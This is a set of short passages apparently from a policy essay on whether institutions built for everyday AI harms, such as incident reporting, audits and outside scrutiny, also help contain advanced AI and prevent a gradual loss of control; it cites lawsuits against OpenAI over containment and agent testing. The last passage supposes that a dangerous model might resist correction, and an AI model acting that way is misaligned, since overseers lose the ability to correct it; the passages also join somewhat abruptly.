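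The usual reply is that governments need the same institutions in either case. Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to both election manipulation and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Regulators could restrict automation in high-stakes decisions, auditors could check AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and agencies could remove harmful systems from positions of authority. For both problems, Bernardi and colleagues recommend mostly measures that both camps could support, such as incident reporting and outside scrutiny of AI companies. They also warn that neglecting an everyday problem can make later ones harder to solve, for instance if mass unemployment destabilises a country.

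The lawsuits against OpenAI already combine the two agendas. The states' complaints cite the attack on Hugging Face alongside harm to children, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint, quoted by Fortune, refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Litigation that began over teenagers' use of chatbots could therefore force the company to disclose how it contains its most advanced systems.

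The reply is much weaker for the other cases. Wage insurance may keep a society stable, but the officials who run it learn nothing about containing a dangerous model, and neither do the people who label songs. A university that runs a trial of an AI tutor learns the useful habit of testing a product before releasing it widely, but a failed lesson plan doesn't resist correction, as a dangerous model might. A legislature short of time could start with incident reporting and outside scrutiny, since these help with both kinds of danger. Universities can test tutors and streaming services can label music without waiting for a new law.
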